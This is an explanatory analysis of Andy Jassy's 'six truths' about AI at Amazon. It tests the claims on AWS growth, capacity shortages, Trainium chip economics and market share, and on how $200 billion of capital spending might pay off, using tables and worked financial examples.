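To reach $1 trillion, AWS has to grow to about 5.4 times its run rate of $184 billion. That takes compound growth of 40% a year over five years, the near end of Jassy's range, or 18% a year over ten, the far end. The slower rate is about what AWS managed in mid-2025, when analysts worried that it was falling behind. Meeting the near end would require AWS to sustain its fastest growth in nearly five years for another five.

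The 40% forecasts for 2027 and 2028 can be tested sooner. If AWS also grows by 40% in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $176 billion. Growth of 40% a year would then take it to $246 billion in 2027 and $344 billion in 2028. AWS would have to add about $70 billion of revenue in 2027, compared with the $21 billion or so it added in 2025.

Going from $344 billion to $1 trillion by 2031 would require growth of about 43% a year, slightly faster than in the two years before. Reaching $1 trillion by 2036 would require only 14% a year.

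Jassy did not forecast AI revenue separately, but AWS is unlikely to grow by 40% unless AI keeps growing much faster than that. The rough estimate of $33 billion for AI's run rate in the third quarter leaves $151 billion for core services. If the core grows by 25% over the next year, it will reach $189 billion. AI would then have to more than double again, to $69 billion, for AWS to grow by 40% to $258 billion. If core growth fell back to 18%, AI would have to reach about $79 billion, nearly two and a half times its estimated level.

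## What are Jassy's "six truths" about AI?

The $15 billion figure appears in the shareholder letter as evidence for the second of six numbered claims about AI, which Jassy called "truths that are hard to debate". He was answering three questions: whether AI is over-hyped, whether it is a bubble, and whether profit margins and the return on invested capital will be attractive. (Return on invested capital is a year's operating profit after tax, divided by the money put into the business.) For Amazon at least, his answers were no, no and yes. In short, his six claims are:

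1. People and companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology.
2. Companies are choosing AWS for AI, as its run rate shows.
3. AWS would be growing faster if it had more capacity to sell.
4. Amazon's own chips lower costs for customers and for AWS.
5. AWS pays for new capacity well before it can bill customers for it, so fast growth reduces free cash flow at first.
6. Customers have already committed to a substantial portion of what AWS's 2026 spending will build.

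Together they make a case for the $200 billion spending plan. If companies are taking up AI quickly and prefer to run it on AWS, AWS should have plenty of customers. If it already has more customers than it can serve, new data centres will bring in revenue soon after they open. Cheaper chips raise the profit on that revenue. The delay between paying and billing explains why free cash flow was shrinking when Jassy wrote and has since turned negative. D'Innocenzio reports that it reached minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. The commitments reduce the risk that the expected customers don't come.

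If the third claim is false, Amazon is building for customers who may not arrive, rather than catching up with demand it cannot yet meet. AWS could have idle machines even if AI spreads as fast as Jassy believes, because customers could go to Microsoft or Google, or the cloud companies could all build too much at once.

### Users and revenue

Jassy wrote that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022, four times faster than TikTok and 15 times faster than Instagram. The numbers match an estimate of monthly users that analysts at the bank UBS published in early 2023, using web-traffic data. OpenAI counts weekly users, a stricter measure. It reported 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*.

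A quick start does not prove much by itself. Meta's social network Threads signed up 100 million people within five days in July 2023 because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps. ChatGPT also had an easy start, since it was free and ran on devices people already owned, but it kept growing. The 900 million weekly users in Jassy's letter match a figure from OpenAI, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for late September.

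OpenAI's user growth has slowed in percentage terms. Its weekly users rose eightfold in about two years to October 2025, then by half in the following year. The latest count may include users of products other than ChatGPT. CTV News reported that OpenAI reached a billion active users later than it had expected, as competition increased.

Revenue is better evidence for Jassy's purpose, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. When OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about 6%. Jassy wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a revenue run rate "reportedly approaching $30 billion". For Anthropic, that was about right on the day of the letter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, puts its first-quarter revenue at $4.7 billion, or $18.8 billion a year, but second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, which implies growth of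 about 35% a month. At that pace, annualized revenue was about $25 billion in March and about $33 billion in April.

It also fits OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore just under $7 billion, a run rate of about $27 billion.

Both companies have grown a great deal since April, and their combined revenue run rate is more than twice what Jassy cited. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

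The growth has been uneven, though. Anthropic's revenue rose 147% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, to $17 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. This matters to Amazon because both companies are large AWS customers.

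### Ten times faster than electricity?

Jassy wrote that when Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, most people saw only a better way to light a room. Electricity then took 40 years "to get where it was going", he wrote, and AI "appears to be moving ten times faster". He did not explain how he arrived at ten. Taken literally, the comparison means that AI will take four years, a period that ends in November 2026 if counted from ChatGPT's launch.

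Forty years is a reasonable figure for electrifying American factories, but too short for homes. Electric motors supplied around 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Only about a third of US homes had electricity in 1920. About nine in ten farms still had none in the mid-1930s, more than 50 years after Edison's station opened.

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had to change their layout first. Few owners would scrap a working factory to do that sooner. Many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, when more factories had a separate motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

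Companies face a similar problem with AI. An insurer can give its staff a chatbot in a week, but it may need years to redesign how it handles claims. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, a US Census Bureau survey found that just under 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services. The share has probably risen since, and CTV News quotes OpenAI as saying its models reach more than two million businesses. Companies also appear to be speeding up. Millward reports that in the third quarter of 2026, customers of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined. Yet on the same October call, Jassy said large companies were still very early in using inference at scale.

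The history of cloud computing also suggests a slower pace. AWS has rented out computing since 2006, but according to Millward, Jassy estimates that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises. He expects that share to reverse over 10 to 20 years.

Jassy may be right that people have tried AI ten times faster than they tried electricity, since they needed no new wiring to try it. But by November 2026 AI had not reorganised "every factory, home, and industry", the way he says electricity did.

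### Four reasons to choose AWS

For the second truth, Jassy gave four reasons customers choose AWS for AI: its range of AI services, the data and applications they already keep there, its core services, and its security and reliability.

Bedrock offers a wide range of models. Jassy said in July that it has hundreds of thousands of customers and added more of them in six months than in its first two years. But its main attraction is Anthropic's Claude, which Google and Microsoft also offer, and Amazon has no leading model of its own. Millward reports that Jassy sees little harm in that, because he expects at least half a dozen comparably good models within a few years, all of them on Bedrock and one of them Amazon's. If he is right, customers will care less about who made the model and more about where they run it, which would suit AWS. But if one developer pulls ahead and keeps its best model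 for its own cloud, Bedrock's wide choice of other models will be less valuable.

Jassy's second reason is mainly about latency, the delay while data travels between computers. A round trip between data centres on opposite coasts of the US takes roughly 60 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond between neighbouring buildings. Someone waiting five seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice the difference, but an agent that looks up 500 records one after another would wait 30 seconds for data to travel between coasts, compared with half a second between neighbouring buildings. Customers can also avoid the cost of moving large amounts of data to another cloud and the security risk of keeping a second copy there.

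So this reason should matter more as companies use more agents. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, made the same argument after the October results (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). This reason matters much less to a developer training a model, who can copy the training data once to wherever chips are available.

AWS's core services are convenient for AI customers who need storage and databases, but its rivals sell similar services. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, attributed Google Cloud's third-quarter growth to strength in both AI and core services.

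Jassy cited only what customers tell AWS to support the fourth reason, and customers who have stayed with a supplier are likely to think well of it. Less than six months before his letter, on October 20, 2025, AWS had one of its worst failures. A fault in the system that keeps track of network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, set off problems across AWS's data centres in northern Virginia. Snapchat, Signal, banks and many other services went down, and AWS took about 15 hours to recover fully.

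AWS's rivals have also had serious outages. Google Cloud failed for several hours in June 2025, and Microsoft's Azure failed nine days after AWS did. Microsoft's recent security record is weaker than AWS's. In 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email. AWS may therefore be as reliable and secure as Jassy claims, but the cloud companies do not publish the figures needed to rank them fairly.

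### A growing business with a shrinking share

AWS is losing market share as AI spreads, which suggests that these advantages don't decide most purchases. The table uses estimates by Synergy Research Group, which tracks spending on cloud infrastructure, and the companies' own revenue, as given in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Revenue growth | Quarterly revenue added |
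|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | 103% | $15.5 billion |

The decline had begun before the letter. AWS's share was 28% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

Jassy has often pointed out that a larger business needs more new revenue to grow by the same percentage. This explains the gap with Azure, which grew faster than AWS but added less revenue. It doesn't explain Google Cloud's faster growth, because Google Cloud also added more revenue than AWS, from less than half the starting size. (Google Cloud's revenue includes its office software, so the comparison isn't exact.) The whole market grew 55% to $168 billion, and AWS took only a little over a fifth of the increase of about $60 billion.

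Synergy's shares cover all cloud infrastructure, and no equivalent estimate exists for AI alone. AWS could lose share overall without losing any in AI, because it has a larger base of older, slower-growing services. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general preference for AWS. The rise in its AI run rate from $15 billion to $25 billion shows that customers are choosing it for AI, but a growing share of their cloud spending is going to other providers. AWS could also be growing more slowly because it has had too little to sell, which is Jassy's third truth.

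### How power and chips limit sales

Jassy told investors in October 2025 that cloud capacity consists of power, data centres and chips, according to Digital Commerce 360. AWS needs all three before it can sell any capacity. For example, if a building has enough electricity for 50,000 AI chips but only 30,000 have arrived, AWS can rent out only 30,000. Even with all 50,000 in place, it can't rent out any until the building is connected to the grid.

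The industry measures capacity in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jassy wrote that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, expected to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027, and was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it.

He did not give the total, but his earlier statements imply a minimum. In October 2025 he said that AWS had twice as much power as in 2022. He also said that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the previous twelve months, more than any other cloud provider, as quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*. If half the total had been added since 2022, including 3.8 gigawatts in a single year, AWS had at least 7.6 gigawatts. Doubling that by the end of 2027 means adding at least another 7.6 gigawatts in a little over two years.

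That is growth of roughly 40% a year, up from about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow at the same rate in 2027 and 2028. For revenue to grow much faster than capacity, AWS would have to earn more from each gigawatt, by raising prices or selling more profitable services.

In October 2026, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio reports. That comes to about 2.25 million chips a year. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a year's worth would need 2.3 to 4.5 gigawatts. This is consistent with the power AWS has been adding.

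AWS is also short of ordinary processors. It turned down two large customers who asked for all of its 2026 Graviton capacity, because other customers needed it.

The shortage continued into the summer. On the July call, Jassy said that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he believed the same would be true in 2027. Millward adds that Jassy called the demand for 2028 "striking". Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion to $220 billion that day, but the extra money will do little to relieve the shortage because higher memory prices caused the increase, according to Fortune (2026).

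### Why outsiders can't measure the shortage

Amazon reports what AWS customers have bought and what they have signed contracts for, but not how many requests it has turned down, so only people inside the company know how much demand AWS could not meet.

Even Amazon may not know accurately how much demand is unmet. Customers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, and to ask several suppliers at once. Suppose an AI developer needs 100 megawatts and asks AWS, Microsoft and Google for 100 each. All three can truthfully report unmet demand, and together they count 300 megawatts. Once one of them delivers, the developer no longer needs the other 200. After the chip shortage of 2021, some customers who had ordered too much from chipmakers cut back sharply. The Graviton requests may partly reflect the same behaviour. Jassy did not name the customers or say what price they had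 offered, and no supplier could meet two requests for its entire supply.

Demand also depends on price. Any cloud company would run out of machines if it charged little enough, so a shortage shows only that customers want more computing capacity than AWS has at today's prices. They might want much less if prices rose enough to cover the full cost of new data centres.

Jassy has a reason to stress the shortage, since it is a more flattering explanation for losing market share than customers preferring Google. Stratechery notes that the other large cloud companies have also said repeatedly that demand exceeds supply, so a shortage alone does not explain why AWS grew more slowly than they did. If AWS did add more power than any competitor in the year to October 2025, it should have been better able than they were to increase sales in 2026.

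AWS's results as the new capacity opened are the best outside evidence for the third truth. Its growth rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39% a year later, and Millward quotes Jassy in October as saying that customers were "gobbling" up capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. Weak demand would have left the added machines idle or forced AWS to cut prices, and either would probably have hurt its profits. AWS's operating income rose 55% over the same year, to $17.8 billion, according to Haranas. That supports Jassy's claim that AWS could sell what it had built by then. It is much weaker evidence about the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, when AWS's competitors will also have more to sell.

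## What do Amazon's own chips add to the case?

Jassy's fourth truth is that Amazon's own chips change "the economics for AWS". If he is right, AWS earns more profit on each dollar of AI revenue and gets more capacity for its capital spending than it would if it bought all its AI chips from Nvidia.

Amazon's Trainium chips do the AI work, while its Graviton chips run websites, databases and most other software. Nitro cards handle a server's networking, storage traffic and security, which leaves the main processor free for the customer's work. AWS also puts Nitro cards in machines with Nvidia chips. Annapurna Labs, a start-up that Amazon bought for $350 million in 2015, designs the chips, as Goldman (2025) recounts.

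Cloud companies design their own chips mainly to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin. In recent years Nvidia has kept 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs Nvidia $10,000 to $12,000 to supply. Amazon can pay a manufacturer directly and keep much of the difference, but it has to pay for the design work. That work costs about the same whether Amazon makes ten thousand chips or a million, so it only pays off in large volumes.

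Amazon can also design a chip around its own servers, cooling and networks, and leave out features that only other buyers need. Having its own chips also makes it somewhat less dependent on Nvidia. According to TIME's *Inside Amazon’s Race to Build the AI Industry’s Biggest Datacenters*, AI companies relied for years on Nvidia alone to design the chips for training the most powerful models. Amazon and Google have since sped up their own chip design to win a larger share of the cloud market.

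Amazon still has to pay other suppliers for its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Trainium needs the same kind of costly memory as Nvidia's products. The rise in memory prices that added $20 billion to Amazon's 2026 spending plan therefore affects Trainium too.

### A run rate that changed scope

Amazon has given three run rates for its chips business in 2026.

| Date | Run rate | Chips that Amazon listed |
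|---|---|---|
| February | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| April | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| July | Over $25 billion | None listed |

Amazon added Nitro to the figure between February and April, so the business did not necessarily double. If sales of Trainium and Graviton were doubling every year, their run rate would have risen from $10 billion to about $12 billion in one quarter, and Nitro would account for the other $8 billion of April's $20 billion. If they grew faster, Nitro contributed less.

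Nitro's revenue is also hard to define. Customers rent a whole machine, not just the Nitro card inside it, so Amazon has to decide how much of the rent to credit to Nitro. Jassy did not explain how Amazon decides this, or whether the full rent for a Trainium machine counts as chip revenue.

If the July figure covers the same three chips as the April one, the chips business grew by about 25% in a quarter. AI revenue grew by about 67% in that quarter. The chips run rate rose by $5 billion and the AI run rate by $10 billion, so at least half of AI's growth came from something other than chip revenue, such as machines with Nvidia chips. Both figures are minimums, so the true split could differ. In October Jassy said the chips business was still growing at triple-digit percentages, according to the Chinese translation of the call in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

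### Why chips and AI revenue can't be added

The AI and chips businesses overlap, so adding their July run rates of more than $25 billion each would count some revenue twice. The table shows how AWS would probably classify four purchases.

| What the customer pays for | Counts as AI revenue? | Counts as chip revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| A Trainium machine | Yes | Yes |
| An Nvidia machine | Yes | Only the part credited to Nitro |
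| Claude on Bedrock, running on Trainium | Yes | Probably in part |
| A web server running on Graviton | No | Yes |

A customer who spends $1 million on Trainium machines could add $1 million to both run rates, but AWS's total revenue would rise by only $1 million. The combined revenue of the two businesses was therefore between $25 billion, if they overlapped completely, and $50 billion, if they did not overlap. That is 15% to 30% of AWS's July run rate. Neither extreme is realistic, because customers rent many Trainium machines for AI and many Graviton machines for other work.

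### The hypothetical $50 billion

Jassy's April letter also includes a different $50 billion figure. He wrote that the chips business would have a run rate of about that much if it were a separate company that sold this year's production to AWS and others. He offered this figure to compare the business with other chip companies, which sell their products instead of renting them out.

A sale brings in revenue sooner than a rental. If Amazon could sell a chip for $20,000 or rent it out for $8,000 a year over five years, renting would bring in twice as much in total, but only $8,000 in the first year. When production is growing quickly, a company that sells chips therefore reports more revenue than one that rents them out.

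The $50 billion also depends on prices that Amazon would have to assume, since it has never sold these chips on the open market. AWS would be the largest buyer, and a company's total revenue excludes sales between its own divisions, so Amazon's total would not rise by $50 billion if it reorganised the business this way.

The number of chips gives a rough check on the $50 billion figure. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported receiving more than 2.1 million AI chips over twelve months, over half of them Trainium. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). At that price, 1.05 million Trainium chips, half the total, would sell for $21 billion to $26 billion. Many of the chips Amazon received were older Trainium2 chips, which would probably sell for less. Graviton,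 Nitro and higher production in 2026 would have to supply the rest of the $50 billion. That is possible, but it means the figure does not measure Amazon's AI chip sales alone.

TechSpot suggests chip revenue could reach $100 billion by the time Amazon ships its first chips to outside customers in late 2027. That projection starts from the hypothetical $50 billion. If the actual run rate of $25 billion doubled every year, it would reach about $70 billion by the end of 2027.

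### How much better is Trainium?

Price-performance is the amount of computing a customer gets for each dollar. A 30% improvement means 30% more computing for the same money, which lowers the cost of a given job by 23%, not 30%. The table converts the claims in Jassy's letter this way.

| Chip | Claimed improvement | Compared with | Cost of the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | Up to 40% | Processors of the type Intel and AMD make | Up to 29% lower |
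| Trainium2 | About 30% | "Comparable GPUs" | About 23% lower |
| Trainium3 | 30% to 40% | Trainium2 | 23% to 29% lower |

Multiplied together, the two Trainium claims imply that Trainium3 does about 70% to 80% more work per dollar than the GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) that Trainium2 competed with. But Nvidia has also improved its chips. If the newer ones do 50% more work per dollar than those older GPUs, Trainium3's lead shrinks to between 13% and 21%.

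All of these claims come from Amazon, which has an interest in the result. In the letter, Amazon does not say which GPUs it compared its chips with, at what prices or on what tasks. Trainium3 was also very new. AWS had installed it in only a few data centres when it launched the chip in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025).

How much faster Trainium4 is than Trainium3 will depend heavily on the task. Amazon says that Trainium4 will have six times the computing performance at one level of numerical precision, but only four times the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can read stored data. A chip generating text often spends more time reading the model's data than calculating. A job limited by memory bandwidth would run about four times as fast on Trainium4, rather than six times.

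SemiAnalysis estimates, which do not rely on Amazon's claims, put the price of Nvidia's comparable GB200 at about $53,000 and Trainium3 at 38% to 47% of that. Trainium3 therefore costs less to buy for the same amount of work if each chip does at least about half as much as a GB200. But slower chips take up more space and may use more electricity for the same job. AWS is short of power, so it could lose sales by installing a cheaper chip that does less work per watt.

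Customers' orders give some support to Amazon's claims. By April Trainium2 had largely sold out, and customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3's supply. Short-term rentals of the previous generation cost more in October than in the first half of the year, according to 鲍. During a shortage, though, customers who would prefer Nvidia chips may rent Trainium because they can't get enough of them.

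Demand was also concentrated. In February Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and more than 500,000 of them were in Project Rainier, a cluster that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's choice of Trainium2 is weaker evidence than the same choice by an unconnected company.

### The work of moving from Nvidia

Jassy expects Trainium to follow the same path as Graviton, which Amazon introduced in 2018, when nearly all cloud software ran on Intel processors. Amazon now says 98% of the top 1,000 EC2 customers use Graviton. Many of them could switch fairly easily, because developers can often convert ordinary programs to a new processor with few changes.

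AI software is harder to move to a different chip. Developers have spent nearly two decades writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and they often tune the most demanding parts for a particular chip. Anthropic's Tom Brown told Semafor that Trainium had required a learning curve and that designing for more than one kind of chip was hugely expensive. He also said it was an advantage that Amazon had agreed to share Trainium2's instruction set, the lowest-level commands that control the chip. Nvidia tries to hide its instruction sets, so Anthropic had hired engineers to reverse engineer them.

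This effort makes more sense for large customers. Ron Diamant, an engineer who helps lead Trainium, told Bloomberg that Anthropic and OpenAI would work hard to get the last 5% of performance from the hardware, according to TechSpot. For a customer spending $10 billion on computing, 5% is worth $500 million, enough to pay for a large engineering team, while for one spending $1 million it is worth $50,000, less than one engineer's salary.

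Amazon therefore offers smaller customers a simpler option, a tool called TorchNeuron that automatically converts software written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework. In October Jassy said that Amazon had just made TorchNeuron open source and that developers would not have to rewrite any code. The converted software may still run less efficiently than code written for the chip.

The start-up Reactor began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Its co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen was surprised by how quickly Trainium was improving, but the company still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. Amazon has also agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and team of Decart AI, which makes tools for running software on different chips. The price is more than 20 times what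 Amazon paid for Annapurna, which suggests that Amazon still sees software as a serious obstacle.

Bedrock customers don't have to change their code to use Trainium. They send a question and pay for the answer, while AWS and the model's developer make the model work on whatever chip AWS chooses. AWS can therefore use more Trainium chips as Bedrock grows. Jassy wrote that most of Bedrock's inference already runs on them.

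### What are the savings worth?

Jassy expects Trainium, "at scale", to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. He also expects running inference on Trainium to give Amazon an operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) several percentage points higher than running it on other companies' chips would.

At AI's current size, the margin advantage from Amazon's own chips adds little to AWS's profit. On $25 billion of yearly AI revenue, 300 basis points are worth $750 million. That is about 1% of AWS's operating income, which was $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $71 billion a year. Jassy's claim covers only inference, so if inference made up 60% of the $25 billion, the gain would be $450 million. If inference revenue reached $100 billion a year, the gain would be $3 billion a year.

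The capital savings seem much larger. If we assume that Trainium hardware does the same work as Nvidia's for 40% less, Amazon saves $20 billion by spending $30 billion on Trainium instead of $50 billion on Nvidia. Savings of that size are plausible for a company spending $220 billion a year, but only if Trainium makes up a large part of its purchases. Designing its own chips does not make land, buildings or power connections cheaper for Amazon.

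The two claims are hard to reconcile unless AI revenue becomes very large or customers receive much of the benefit. Companies record the cost of a chip as depreciation, spread over the years they use it. If Amazon saved $20 billion a year and used its chips for five years, its yearly depreciation would eventually be $20 billion lower. If AWS kept all of that as profit, revenue would have to be $400 billion for the gain to equal 500 basis points (5%) of margin. That is more than twice AWS's entire run rate. The comparison is rough, because the capital savings may include chips for training and the margin claim does not.

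AWS passes on some of the benefit to customers. Jassy said in October that they had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Graviton and Trainium. If they spent about $6.25 billion on Amazon's chips that quarter, as the July run rate implies, they would otherwise have paid $8.25 billion, or about a third more. That difference is close to Amazon's price-performance claims, which Amazon may have used to calculate the savings. Customers saved the full amount only if they would have bought just as much computing at the higher price.

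### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Until now, customers have been able to use Trainium only by renting it from AWS. In April Jassy said it was "quite possible" that Amazon would sell the chips to other companies, and in October he said it intended to start in late 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) notes that Amazon's announcement gave no prices, customer names or technical details.

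Amazon plans to start by selling complete systems that customers can install in their own data centres, and it could sell Graviton later. TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium in buildings that AWS did not design and with other companies' networking equipment. Amazon will lose part of the advantage of having designed the chips for its own servers, because they will also have to work reliably elsewhere.

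Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips and AI models, told Bloomberg that the main difficulty would be getting enough supply from TSMC. If chips are the limit, every Trainium that Amazon sells is one fewer for AWS to rent out. If AWS runs short of power or buildings first, it could sell chips that would otherwise go unused. Jassy expects AWS to be short of capacity throughout 2027, so the effect of chip sales on AWS's rentals depends on which of these runs out first.

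Outside sales would also bring in cash without requiring Amazon to build data centres to house the chips. But they would make its run rates harder to interpret. A $2 billion sale would add $8 billion to a run rate based on that quarter, even if the customer never bought another chip.

### Still buying from Nvidia

Amazon still buys Nvidia chips in large numbers. In April it announced that it would deploy more than one million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026, and Jassy wrote that some customers would always choose Nvidia.

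Trainium's share of Amazon's chip purchases is also smaller by value than by number. If 55% of the 2.1 million AI chips were Trainium, at $22,500 each, and the rest were Nvidia chips at $53,000, Amazon would have spent about $26 billion on Trainium and $50 billion on Nvidia, about two-thirds of the total. At those prices, Trainium would have to make up about 70% of the chips for Amazon to spend as much on it as on Nvidia.

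## How is $200 billion of spending supposed to pay for itself?

When Jassy published his letter, Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 was about 13 times AWS's AI run rate. The two figures don't cover the same things, so the ratio doesn't mean Amazon is spending $13 to earn $1.

In its February results, Amazon described the $200 billion plan as spending "across Amazon" and named robotics and satellites alongside AI and chips. Some of the money also goes to warehouses, and part of AWS's share pays for core services.

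Jassy wrote in Amazon's shareholder letter that AWS would not earn money from much of its 2026 spending until 2027 and 2028. The $15 billion run rate came from capacity that Amazon had paid for earlier, when it was spending much less.

The $15 billion is revenue for one year, while the $200 billion buys assets that last many years. A landlord who builds a house for $300,000 and rents it out for $24,000 a year has spent 12.5 times the yearly rent, and may still earn a good return.

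It is fairer to compare AWS's growth with the previous year's spending. Amazon spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2025, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. Over the following year, AWS's run rate rose by $52 billion, or about 45 cents for each dollar spent. The comparison is rough because some of the growth came from machines AWS already had and some of the spending went to warehouses.

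Even if all $15 billion of AI revenue had been profit, it would have covered only 7.5% of the $200 billion plan. The rest had to come from core services, Amazon's other businesses and lenders. The plan pays off only if AI revenue becomes several times larger.

### From payment to profit

AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear before it can bill customers for using them. According to the letter, the wait is typically 6 to 24 months, depending on the component. Data centres last 30 years or more, and their equipment lasts five to six years.

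Free cash flow and operating profit record this spending at different times. If Amazon pays $100 for a new data centre, free cash flow falls by $100 straight away. Operating profit falls only once the data centre opens and yearly depreciation begins.

Suppose AWS spends $60 on equipment that lasts 5.5 years and $40 on buildings that last 30. The asset lives come from the letter, but the dollar amounts are invented. Yearly depreciation is $10.91 for the equipment ($60 ÷ 5.5) plus $1.33 for the buildings ($40 ÷ 30), or $12.24 in total.

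Suppose AWS wants a 12% return on the original $100 after paying 20% tax. It then needs $15 of operating profit a year. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of revenue, the other 70% has to cover both depreciation and profit:

0.7 × revenue = $12.24 + $15

Revenue therefore has to be about $39 a year for every $100 spent. The operating margin is then 39%, close to AWS's overall margin.

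The next table changes one assumption at a time. The profit and return columns keep yearly revenue at $39 while the equipment is working, and the last column gives the revenue needed to restore the 12% return.

| Case | Average yearly operating profit | Return after tax | Revenue needed for 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $15 | 12% | $39 |
| Equipment costs $70 instead of $60 | $13 | 10% | $44 |
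| Finished data centre waits a year for power | $10 | 8% | $48 |
| Chips and other equipment last three years | $6 | 5% | $52 |

The one-year delay is expensive because the chips become obsolete 5.5 years after delivery even if they sit unused for the first year, so AWS can sell only 4.5 years of computing from them. A delay before AWS buys the chips costs much less because only the $40 building sits idle, which costs $2 for the year at 5% interest.

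Jassy made a similar case on the July call with Amazon's own numbers. According to Millward, he said that servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years, and that customers usually contract for AI capacity for at least five. In the example, AWS has about $27 a year left after running costs, so it recovers the $60 of equipment in 2.2 years but needs 3.7 years to recover the full $100, which includes the building. Jassy's figure probably leaves out the building.

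He expects each building to house five or six generations of servers, which fits a building that lasts 30 years and equipment that lasts 5.5. Later generations should have better economics, because AWS doesn't have to pay for the building again. But the price of computing tends to fall, so they may bring in less revenue for the same work.

### Why free cash flow gets worse first

AWS goes through this cycle repeatedly because it starts new data centres every year, and each year's spending has been larger than the last. The next table applies the example to a business that raises its spending for three years and then holds it steady. Each year's spending starts to bring in cash the following year, at $27 for every $100. The amounts are before tax.

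| Year | Spending | Cash from earlier spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | -$100 |
| 2 | $160 | $27 | -$133 |
| 3 | $220 | $71 | -$149 |
| 4 | $240 | $131 | -$109 |
| 5 | $240 | $196 | -$44 |
| 6 | $240 | $262 | $22 |

Every data centre in this table is a success, yet the business has negative free cash flow for five years and needs $535 from elsewhere. In year 3, its worst year for cash, it reports an operating profit of $39. Negative free cash flow is therefore weak evidence that the investment is failing. But a company whose data centres were going to fail would also have negative free cash flow at first, so the early years alone can't confirm Jassy's explanation.

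The recovery depends on spending growth slowing. If the business kept raising its spending by 50% a year, free cash flow would keep getting worse.

### What AWS has to earn

The example gives a rough revenue target for Amazon. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan to $220 billion. If AWS receives three-quarters of that, its share is $165 billion. At $39 of yearly revenue for every $100 spent, AWS would have to bring in about $64 billion a year from that investment.

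If AWS grows by 40% in 2027, as Jassy forecasts, it will add about $70 billion. On these assumptions, that growth is only just enough to pay for the spending, because some of the new equipment replaces old machines and adds no revenue. If AWS grew by 25% instead, it would add $44 billion, and the return in the example would drop from 12% to about 5%.

The higher memory prices behind the July increase make the target harder to reach, because Amazon is largely paying more for the same capacity. AWS has to pass that cost on to customers or accept a lower return.

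### The cash so far

Amazon's cash from operations has grown quickly since 2024, but its spending has grown much faster.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
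| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | -$7.6 billion |
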